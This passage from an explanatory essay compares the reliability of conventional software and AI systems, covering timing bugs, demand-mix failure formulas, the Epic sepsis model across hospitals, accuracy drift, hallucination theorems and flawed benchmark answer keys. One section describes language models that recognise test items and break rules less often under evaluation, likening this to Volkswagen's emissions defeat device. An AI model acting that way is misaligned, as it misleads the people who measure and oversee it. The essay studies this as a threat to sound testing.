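If that gap lasts ten microseconds and sales arrive at random, about once a second on average, another sale falls into the gap about once in 100,000 sales. At that rate, the program makes the mistake a little less than once a day, and a tester watching for a whole day would have about a 42 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. At 100 sales a second, the mistake affects about one sale in 1,000 and occurs every ten seconds on average. With the same code and type of request, a hundredfold increase in sales produces 10,000 times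 as many failures per day.

Such faults are also hard to repair. Pausing the program to inspect it changes the timing, which may make the failure disappear. Yin and colleagues found that 39 per cent of fixes for concurrency bugs, which arise when several activities run at once, were incorrect, the highest share among the common bug types they compared.

Other failures depend on how long a program has been running. A program that repeatedly reserves memory without releasing it may work for weeks and then run out. A restart frees the memory but leaves the fault in the code. Operators sometimes schedule restarts for this reason, and engineers built them into the system that collected billing data for most telephone exchanges in the United States.

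### Can programmers explain and remove the faults they find?

Defenders of the contrast can accept all this evidence and reply that once programmers know about a fault in ordinary code, they can usually locate it, explain why it causes failures, and remove it. The standard remedy for the ticket website is to make each sale finish reading and storing the number before the next begins, which prevents the mistake at any level of traffic.

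The Ariane inquiry also supports this reply. The Inquiry Board began work on 13 June 1996 and reported on 19 July. By then investigators had identified the conversion that failed, confirmed it from the memory of the recovered units, and reproduced the failure in a simulation using the real flight data. The Board's first recommendation was to switch off the alignment routine immediately after lift-off.

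Programmers can sometimes go further and use formal verification, which means proving that a program has a certain property for every permitted input. This used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its Claude model proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. The Russian news site OpenNET reported in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs totaled about 180 million lines, with around 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. The work also found hundreds of faults that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them.

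According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), these proofs cover only 239 entry points into the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. They establish that the code will not crash, misuse memory or violate the checks its programmers wrote into it, but a video decoder could meet all these conditions and still show the wrong picture.

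A proof also holds only under its assumptions about the environment. If engineers had tried to prove that Ariane's alignment routine could handle every possible velocity, the attempt would have failed at the unprotected conversion and revealed the fault. A proof limited to Ariane 4's trajectory would have succeeded, but it would not have applied to Ariane 5's.

Finding a fault that produces a wrong answer without a crash requires knowing the right answer. Automated tools usually miss such faults because nothing crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with these faults, in which a program breaks an often unwritten rule about how it should behave.

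Pogorelec (2026) describes the experiment in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*. Researchers tested the model Claude Mythos 5 on code containing 21 known faults of this kind. Given only the code, it found 11 by code review and eight by trying to argue informally that the code was correct. Fuzzing with the model's help found none. The model did much better when the researchers also supplied the rule that each fault broke, finding 20 by code review and all 21 by informal argument. A missing rule is not always an obstacle, though, since a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, found 15 by code review without the rules.

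Many ordinary programs have precise rules of this kind. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression method conforms to its published standard. No comparable standard defines which messages a spam filter should block. A handwritten filter lacks one too, so having a precise rule depends on the task as well as on whether developers wrote or trained the system.

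Conventional software can keep faults for decades, and a change of environment can make a harmless fault disastrous. The evidence therefore supports only a narrower contrast with AI systems, which concerns how errors are repaired. When programmers find a fault in conventional software, they can often state exactly which conditions trigger it and show that a repair works under all of them, whereas retraining a model to correct one error can change its behaviour elsewhere.

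## How far does an AI system's failure rate depend on where it is used?

Any system that fails more often on some demands than on others has a failure rate that depends on its users. Let fᵢ be the fraction of demands that are of kind i, and pᵢ the probability that the system fails on a demand of that kind. The overall failure rate per demand is then

F = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₖpₖ

Zhao gives the most detailed version of this sum, which treats every possible input as a separate kind. In this version, if a deterministic program starts each demand in the same state, every pᵢ is either 0 or 1, and F is the share of demands whose input makes the program fail.

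### The same system with a different mix of demands

Suppose a system fails on 0.1 per cent of easy demands and 4 per cent of hard ones. If 5 per cent of demands are hard, the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 4, or about 0.3 per cent. For a customer who sends 20 per cent hard demands, it is 0.80 × 0.1 + 0.20 × 4, or about 0.9 per cent. The failure rate triples although the system is the same. The chance of handling 100 independent demands without a failure falls from 0.74 to 0.41.

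The increase equals the change in the share of hard demands (15 percentage points) times the difference between the two failure probabilities (3.9 percentage points). Both have to be large for the mix of demands to matter much. A system that failed on 0.3 per cent of both easy and hard demands would have the same failure rate for every customer.

Engineers who know the failure probability for each kind of demand can calculate the rate for a new customer without more testing. But they need enough tests of each kind. Among 1,000 demands in the original mix, only 50 are hard, and about two of those would fail, which is too few for a good estimate. Zhao notes that testers can run more of the failure-prone cases and then reweight the results to match actual use.

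The event model of Hong and colleagues is essentially the same sum, with arrival rates per hour in place of frequencies. If 1,000 demands arrive per hour in the original mix, the 50 hard ones cause two failures and the 950 easy ones cause about one. An operator can lower the arrival rate of hard cases by sending them elsewhere.

The failure probability sometimes depends on the arrival rate. On the ticket website described earlier, each sale is more likely to go wrong when there are more sales per second, so the environment affects both. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that interactions between environment, data and algorithm complicate the modelling.

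### When the right answer changes, or the input is new

A change in the mix alters only the frequencies in the sum. Two other changes can look similar in a failure record but need different remedies.

The right answer can change even when what users ask stays the same. Suppose a shop's assistant tells customers that they have 30 days to return a purchase, and the shop shortens the period to 14. Customers ask the same question as often as before and get the same reply, but it is now wrong. Reweighting old test results would not reveal this, because the testers marked those replies as correct.

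The system can also receive an input unlike any in its training data. Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier for handwritten digits, trained without any examples of 0 or 1. An ordinary classifier has to choose one of the labels it knows, so this one would label every 0 and 1 as a digit from 2 to 9. If all ten digits are equally common in use, these errors alone make it fail on 20 per cent of inputs, however well it did in tests on the other eight digits, and the testers' calculation does not include them.

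As a partial remedy, a system could flag unfamiliar images and ask a person to read them. It could identify them by their distance from the nearest known digit in the network's internal representation. When Hong and colleagues measured this distance, it separated the zeros and ones from the other digits. Two missing digits are an easy case, however, and a new object on a road may resemble a familiar one much more closely.

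### A sepsis model in different hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of patient-record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, so researchers could measure how the same system performed in many places.

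They usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. According to Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first sepsis model, from three sites. Outside researchers reported 0.54 to 0.72 from 11 sites, with a pooled value of 0.65.

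Part of this gap comes from different definitions of sepsis. One of the outside studies, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covered 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The researchers used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use, and excluded scores from after treatment began. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition.

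A comparison of nine hospitals gives better evidence about the environment, because one team evaluated the model at all of them. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across more than 800,000 patient encounters, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. Figures that Patel and colleagues obtained from the team show an AUROC of 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12 per cent of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where fewer than 5 per cent did. The hospitals in between did not follow the pattern consistently.

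The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients. If so, the demand-mix formula applies here, because a hospital with sicker patients gives the model more of the comparisons it tends to get wrong.

The mix of patients can also change quickly within one hospital. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts as the first COVID-19 patients arrived. Within about three weeks, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. They did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. But the University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many.

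Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had adjusted the model this way.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Alert score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged encounters with sepsis |
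|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites, which means it ranked 35 per cent of patient pairs the wrong way round at its worst site and 16 per cent at its best. For the second version, these figures were 18 and 8 per cent. The error rate roughly halved, but it was still a little over twice as high at the worst hospital as at the best.

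Which hospital is best depends on how failure is defined. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, yet a larger share of its alerts were false than at Oregon or Emory, partly because so few of its patients had sepsis. At Emory, the AUROC was 0.90 when the researchers scored each encounter once, and 0.76 when they scored every prediction made during a patient's stay. That gap is wider than the one between the best and worst hospitals in the table. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version, and some of that spread may also come from differences in scoring.

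A hospital's routines also matter, because one with a faster laboratory gets usable predictions for more of its patients from the same software. Epic advises against relying on the second version's scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis before then. They made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10 per cent at Emory.

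The alerts may also have made the model look more accurate than it was, because the researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. However, the recorded rate of sepsis did not rise after hospitals installed the new version.

### Losing accuracy over time

A model's environment can change over time even if the model is always used in the same place. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) combined four standard types of model with 32 datasets on weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. They simulated 20,000 deployments for each of the 128 combinations. In each simulation, they trained the model on one year of data, tested it some time later, and divided its error on that test by its error at the time of training.

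Accuracy declined as the models aged in 91 per cent of the combinations. The researchers had avoided data with abrupt changes, so most of the models got worse even though the data looked steady. Some models declined gradually, and others worked well for a year before their errors grew sharply.

The 91 per cent is the share of combinations that got worse and does not show how much worse they got. The combinations are not independent, since 15 of the 32 datasets record delays at US airports and 11 record US share prices. All four models were small by current standards, and each predicted a single number.

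A known weakness of random forests, one of the model types, may account for some of the decline. A random forest predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so it can never predict a share price above the highest price in its training year. If a share rises steadily, the model will eventually be wrong, even without any abrupt change. A linear model, which fits a straight line, can follow the same rise. Vela and colleagues found that on one set of weather data, a neural network began to fail after a year while a linear model stayed accurate.

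Later measurements show that the decline can also be small. In *Drift Happens* (2026), eight text models tested on data from an archive of scientific papers lost only 2.5 to 2.9 per cent. They included ModernBERT, a language model first trained on a broad body of text, as well as much simpler networks. ModernBERT lost the least, but by a narrow margin, so broad training made little difference on this task.

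Retraining can often recover the lost accuracy. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) compares a model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated every month, and the gap between them widens over the years. The same method avoided the old model's extra errors when trained on newer data, so those errors were not a limit of the method.

An agent's performance may decline even if its model and external environment stay the same. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tested agents that store notes from earlier sessions and use them later. These notes become part of the agent's environment, and the agent can get worse while the model's parameters stay fixed because the notes lose detail, conflict with one another or go out of date. The decline is hard to notice because the agent's replies may still be well written.

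### Language models and their users

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, applied the demand-mix formula to two sets of reading questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered about 90 per cent of one set correctly and 84 per cent of the other. If the share of questions from the harder set rises from 10 to 90 per cent, Claude's failure rate rises from about 11 to 15 per cent. GPT-4o, an older model, answered 91 per cent of the easier set and 55 per cent of the harder set correctly, so the same change raises its failure rate from about 13 to 41 per cent.

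The 55 per cent figure should be treated with some caution because it conflicts with the study's overall results. In the mix of tasks used for those results, a model with that score could get at most about 77 per cent of all tasks right, yet the study reports 80 per cent or above for all four models and ranks GPT-4o second. The mixes were also made up for illustration rather than drawn from records of what users ask. Still, the example shows that two models with nearly equal scores on one test can differ greatly in how much their performance depends on what users ask.

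In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) took a million requests that people had sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 and sorted the English ones by date, place and type of user. They then trained two copies of the same model, one on requests from the group it would serve and the other on requests from a different group or an earlier period. Both copies answered the same new requests, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

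The copy trained elsewhere lost 73 per cent of these comparisons on average over 192 settings, and 88 per cent when the two copies came from different user groups. Two equally good models would each lose at most half. Each of the eight user groups provided both familiar and unfamiliar training data, so better training answers in one group cannot easily explain the average.

These percentages measure how models compare with each other, not how often they fail. A model could lose every comparison by a small margin and still give each user an acceptable answer. The experiment also used fairly small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, trained for the purpose. It supports the claim that the fit between training data and users affects quality, but it does not estimate how often a commercial chatbot fails outside its tests.

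### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a system responds to a demand the same way in a test as in use. A language model may not, because test questions often have recognisable features, such as invented names or an unusually tidy problem, and these may change its response.

Suppose a model breaks a rule on 2 per cent of ordinary demands but on only 0.5 per cent of those it identifies as tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of the test items, the measured failure rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2, or 0.8 per cent. The true rate in use, 2 per cent, is 2.5 times as high. A test of 10,000 items would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.6 to 1.0 per cent, which excludes the true rate, and adding more items would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

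Reweighting cannot correct this, because the failure probabilities can be wrong even when the mix of demands is right. Testers can make test items harder to tell from real ones, for example by copying them from records of actual use, or they can count failures after release. Tests could also overstate the failure rate if a model breaks a rule only because the scenario seems unreal.

Ordinary software can behave differently in a test too. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and run the full emissions controls only during them. Somebody had to write that rule, and an investigator with access to the code could find it. A language model can learn during training to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

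### Is the difference open inputs or sensitivity?

Some AI systems' accuracy changes little across places or over time. Epic also sells a model that predicts when a patient will suddenly get worse, and Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.79 for it in outside studies, almost the same as Epic's own 0.80. Some of Vela's models stayed accurate for years. Results from other places can also partly predict how a system will perform in a new one. The second sepsis model beat the first at all four sites, so a hospital could have used the other hospitals' results to choose between them, but not to forecast its own number of false alarms.

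Ordinary software does not always depend on its environment less than AI does. The sepsis model made about twice as many ranking errors at the worst hospital as at the best. The failure rate of Rushby's text editor differed about sixfold between users, and the failure rate of Ariane's alignment software differed far more between rockets. These are different measures of very different systems, and one of the examples is only an illustration, but they don't support a general claim that AI varies more.

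Openness, meaning that engineers cannot list the demands on a system in advance, does not reliably separate AI from ordinary software. A chatbot or an agent on the web is open in this sense, but the sepsis model reads a fixed set of entries from a patient's record, and its performance still varied widely. Some ordinary programs are also very open, such as a video decoder, which has to accept files from anyone.

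The alternative is sensitivity, meaning that the system treats inputs differently when it should treat them the same. In Zhao's example, a language model answers one wording of a question correctly and fails on another. But sensitivity does not explain the sepsis results very well either, because a handwritten rule that looked for the usual signs of infection would also have trouble where many patients show those signs for other reasons.

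The formula suggests a simpler difference. Ordinary programs sometimes work correctly on every demand in their specification. All their failure probabilities are then zero, so no change in the mix of those demands can make them fail. As long as a model makes errors on many kinds of demand, its failure rate rises and falls with the mix. The claim that AI depends more on its environment therefore rests partly on the other premise, that some of its errors cannot be removed.

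## Are some AI errors impossible to remove?

People call an error irreducible for at least four different reasons:

- **Missing information:** the inputs do not settle the answer.
- **Limited computation:** the inputs settle the answer, but finding it takes more time or computing power than the system has.
- **Finite training data:** the system has had too few examples to learn the answer from.
- **Disagreement:** people differ over the right answer, or the answer key is wrong.

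Each has its own remedy, such as a new measurement or a faster computer.

### Missing information

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any predictor can reach from a given set of inputs. For each input x, the best strategy is to give the most probable answer y. The predictor is then wrong whenever one of the other answers is the true one, so

Bayes error = average over x of (1 − the largest P(y|x))

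Suppose 1,000 patients have identical readings, but 700 have condition A and 300 have condition B. A program that receives only the readings cannot tell the patients apart. If it always answers A, it is wrong for 300 patients, or 30 per cent. Guessing A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent of the time would raise the error rate to 42 per cent. No amount of debugging, training or computing power can reduce the error rate below 30 per cent.

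A new test can. Suppose it is positive for 90 per cent of patients with A and 10 per cent of patients with B.

| Test result | Patients with A | Patients with B | Best answer | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 630 | 30 | A | 30 |
| Negative | 70 | 270 | B | 70 |

The best rule now makes 100 errors, so the Bayes error has fallen to 10 per cent. A second, equally accurate test with independent errors would reduce it to 6.4 per cent. An error is therefore irreducible only for a given set of inputs. The early blood count in Epic's second sepsis model is an example of an added input.

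The Bayes error also depends on the mix of patients. At a hospital where 900 of the 1,000 patients have A, always answering A makes 100 errors. After a negative test, A and B are equally likely, with 90 patients each, so the best rule still makes 100 errors. The test therefore removes no errors at this hospital, although it removes two thirds of them at the other.

A handwritten diagnostic rule that used the same readings would face the same limit, so the limit is not specific to trained models. Whether engineers would count the rule's 300 wrong diagnoses as failures depends on the program's specification. The program works perfectly if it is only required to apply the rule, but it fails on 30 per cent of patients if it is required to identify their condition.

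The Bayes error is usually unknown outside made-up examples. Real patients seldom have identical records, so nobody can count how often patients with the same record have different diagnoses. A system's measured error rate is only an upper limit on the Bayes error, and may remain far above it even after the system stops improving.

A system can also discard information in its inputs. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from only the two before it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of completing "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but both sentences end in "out of", so a trigram model makes the same prediction for both. If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. A model that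 uses the whole sentence does not have this limit.

### Limited computation

The route planner's deadline failures, which became rarer on a faster computer, came from limited computation. Language models offer a simpler example. In ten separate trials, the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered either two or three each time. The question contains everything needed to answer it, so the Bayes error is zero. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues suggest that part of the difficulty is that language models process text in chunks called tokens instead of single letters. The model receives "DEEPSEEK" as D, EEP, SEE and K.

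Other problems may be too hard for any practical computer to solve, whether it runs AI or ordinary software. An encrypted message can fully determine the original text, but recovering that text without the key may take far too long.

### The constant in scaling laws

Formulas for the performance of language models contain a constant that can look like a measured limit on their accuracy. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero if the model was certain of the right token, and about 0.69 if it gave that token a probability of one half.

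Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They described the average loss by a scaling law, a formula for how it falls as models and training data grow:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. As N and D grow, the two fractions shrink towards zero and only E remains. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, meaning the unpredictability that even an ideal predictor would face.

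The original Chinchilla study estimated the irreducible loss at 1.6934. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published figure and obtained 1.8172, with a standard error of 0.03. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and it had also produced confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

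The two fits give similar predictions for Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues later trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The original formula gives a loss of about 1.92 and the revised one about 1.97. However, they disagree substantially about how far Chinchilla is from the limit. The part of the loss that a larger model or more data could remove is 0.23 in the original formula and only 0.16 in the revised one.

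Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found this problem in four published sets of training runs. For each set, they searched for formulas that fitted the data at least as well as the one a standard procedure produced, and extended them to 300 times the largest amount of computing in the data. Their estimates of the computing needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Imperfect fitting caused some of that difference, but on artificial data, even formulas within 1 per cent of the best possible fit gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 75. Estimates of E deserve the same caution because they extrapolate to unlimited model size and data.

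Even an exact value of E would not measure how often a model gives wrong answers. Suppose people complete "For lunch I had a" with "salad" half the time and "sandwich" the other half. A perfect predictor gives each word a probability of one half, so its loss on that word is 0.69, even though neither word is a mistake. A loss of 1.8172 is equivalent to the uncertainty among about six equally likely tokens, and much of that uncertainty exists because a text can continue in many acceptable ways.

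A low loss also does not guarantee correct answers. If a model gives the right token a probability of only 1 per cent once in every 10,000 tokens, those mistakes add less than 0.0005 to its average loss, even though one of them could be in the dose of a medicine.

### A proof that every model fails somewhere

Researchers have tried to establish limits on false statements more directly. They often call a plausible but false statement by a language model a hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define the term more broadly. They assume that every question has exactly one correct answer and count any other answer as a hallucination. They treat a language model as a program that always produces an answer, and allow it unlimited training data and time.

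The proof uses a method called diagonalisation. List all the models in some set that a program can enumerate, including every stage of each model's training, and list all possible questions. Then define the correct answer to each question so that it differs from the answer of the model with the same number. With three models and yes-or-no questions, the construction might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
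|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | no | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Correct answer, by definition | no | yes | no |

Model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2 and model 3 on question 3. The same construction works for an endless list of models, so every model on the list is wrong at least once.

Xu and colleagues then strengthen the result by making the correct answer to question i differ from the answers of models 1 through i, which is possible when answers can be any text and not just yes or no. Every model is then wrong on infinitely many questions. Model 3, for example, is wrong on question 3 and every later question.

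In the proof, the correct answers are chosen after the list of models is fixed, so the result does not identify any real question that a model must get wrong. The chosen answers are computable, so some program outside the list gives all of them. The proof also uses no property of training or neural networks, so it applies equally to handwritten question-answering programs. It therefore gives no reason to expect AI to be less reliable than ordinary software.

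### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

A model's reliability depends less on how many questions it gets wrong than on how often users ask those questions. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets every question after the twentieth wrong will fail on infinitely many questions, but only about once in a million uses.

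Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, turn this idea into a theorem. They accept a stronger version of Xu's result, in which every possible program fails infinitely often on the same set of correct answers. They then prove that, for any such set, enough training data can make the probability of failure arbitrarily small.

Their proof uses a program that simply memorises its training examples and gives a blank reply to anything else:

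1. Very long questions are rare, so choose a length that almost no question exceeds.
2. Only finitely many questions are that short.
3. With enough training examples, the program will have memorised almost every short question that users are likely to ask.

A blank reply counts as a failure unless it is an acceptable answer, so the program does not succeed just by refusing to respond. The theorem assumes that training questions are drawn independently from the same distribution as users' questions, and that every training answer is acceptable. If the users or the right answers change after training, the guarantee no longer holds.

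The amount of data required can also be absurdly large. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of possible strings, and 26 letters and a space can form about 4 × 10^28 strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that regularities in real language could reduce the amount. They aimed to refute a claim of impossibility and do not offer memorisation as a practical method.

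The theorem weakens the case for treating all intrinsic errors as a constant when modeling reliability growth. Under its assumptions, errors due to finite training data become rarer as the data grow, so their rate can tend to zero, as the failure rate does in a classical reliability growth model. An AI model trained on a given amount of data still fails at some positive rate, which may remain high for as long as its developers can afford to train it.

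### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, estimate how large that rate might be for statements of arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. The estimate applies to calibrated models, whose probabilities match real frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, for example, it rains about 30 per cent of the time.

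The argument has three steps:

1. The share of training facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next fact will be new. This is the Good-Turing estimate, an established result in statistics. If 200 out of 1,000 facts appear once, about 20 per cent of further facts should be new.
2. A calibrated model must therefore give new statements a total probability of about 20 per cent.
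3. The model cannot tell which new statements are true, and false ones far outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that 20 per cent goes to false statements.

The theorem assumes that the training documents are independent, contain no falsehoods and state at most one such fact each. It also assumes that the model generates text without a prompt and that, given the training data, unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true.

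*Innovation* (2026) explains that the framework counts a statement as a fact if it can occur in the documents the training data come from, and has no separate notion of truth. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one.

Kalai and Vempala write that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. It gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or about facts that appear many times in the training data. But they also note that in many kinds of data, the share of items seen only once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. If that holds for the facts users ask about, collecting more text will reduce hallucination much more slowly than Suzuki's theorem might suggest.

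### From classifying statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues extend this result to models that receive questions and may reply "I don't know". They claim that a model that would do badly at deciding whether a given response is valid must also make errors when generating responses.

In the version without prompts, let V be the set of valid responses and Err the set of plausible but wrong ones, with |V| and |Err| their sizes. Half the items in the classification test are valid responses, drawn with the frequencies of the training distribution. The other half are wrong responses, all equally likely. A language model becomes a classifier if it accepts every response to which it gives a probability above 1/|Err| and rejects the rest. If c is the share of test items it classifies wrongly, then

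rate of generating errors ≥ 2c − |V|/|Err| − δ

Here δ measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted responses and their true frequency. The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately:

- **Accepting a wrong response:** each wrong response makes up 1/(2|Err|) of the test, but the model generates an accepted one with probability above 1/|Err|. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation errors as to c.
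- **Rejecting valid responses:** if these make up a share r of the test, they make up 2r of the training distribution. The model's total probability for rejected responses must then be at least 2r − δ. Valid responses can account for at most |V|/|Err| of it, because the model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|Err|. The rest goes to wrong responses.

Adding the two parts gives the bound.

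For questions about people's birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Let s be the share of the N training examples that answer a question appearing only once with an answer. If birthdays follow no pattern, then with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

rate of generating errors ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With s = 0.2 and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 8 per cent for a million training examples and 19 per cent for a billion. With s fixed, the minimum rises because the third term, which allows for chance in the sample, shrinks as N grows, not because more data makes the model worse.

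The bound matters most for base models, which have completed only pretraining, the first stage of training, where they learn to predict text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave the accepted responses too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities up or down would lower its loss, so training pushes it towards calibration. Later training can undo this. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred answers.

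### Declining to answer

A system can avoid false statements by answering only when it has good grounds. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the system never makes a false statement, but it can help only with calculations and stored facts.

The patient example shows the same trade-off. With the first test, the best rule is wrong for 100 out of 1,000 patients. If the program diagnoses only the 660 patients with a positive result and refers the other 340 to a specialist, it is wrong for 30 patients, or about 4.5 per cent of those it diagnoses. This rate can be lower than the Bayes error of 10 per cent because the Bayes error applies only when the program must diagnose every patient. But if the program was meant to diagnose everyone, each referral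 also counts as a failure.

Common tests discourage models from declining to answer. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On those nine, a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", so even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn zero, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

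p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model that is 80 per cent likely to be right would lose one point on average by answering. This could reduce false statements without giving the model any new knowledge, provided that its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

A system can also look up a missing fact. A birthday that never appeared in training may be on a public web page, and a search adds that page to the system's inputs, just as the new test added information about the patients. Search does not help when the fact is not recorded anywhere, or when the system finds the right page but misreads it.

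### Wrong answer keys

Some apparent limits on accuracy come from errors in the tests. If 5 per cent of the answers in a test's answer key are wrong, a perfect system will always score 95 per cent, and its score will look the same as that of a system with errors its developers can't remove.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked for such mistakes in samples from fifteen benchmarks that many researchers considered nearly solved. They gave each question to several language models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer key and removed ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete questions. One arithmetic problem began with ten cattle stalls and later referred to twenty.

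The results for four of the benchmarks, averaged over the models tested, were:

| Benchmark | Task | Error rate before cleaning | Error rate after cleaning | Share of errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Simple arithmetic problems | 6.3% | 1.6% | 77% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.4% | 1.9% | 48% |
| SQuAD2.0 | Questions about a passage | 22.5% | 6.0% | 82% |
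| Winograd WSC | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 8.3% | 7.7% | 10% |

Most of the apparent errors on SVAMP and SQuAD2.0 were therefore not the models' mistakes, while nearly all of those on Winograd WSC were. The method can also miss bad questions, because the researchers did not inspect questions where every model's answer matched the key.

Tests of agents have the same problem. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, 24 of the 50 airline tasks reportedly contained errors. If all 24 counted a correct result as a failure, a perfect agent would score 52 per cent.

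Some genuine errors remained after the cleaning, and a few followed odd patterns. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked how many six-seat buses a school needed for 4,422 students. It correctly calculated 737, then rounded this whole number up to 738. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20 per cent of the time. When asked which of two events happened second, three other models named the first in more than 85 per cent of cases.

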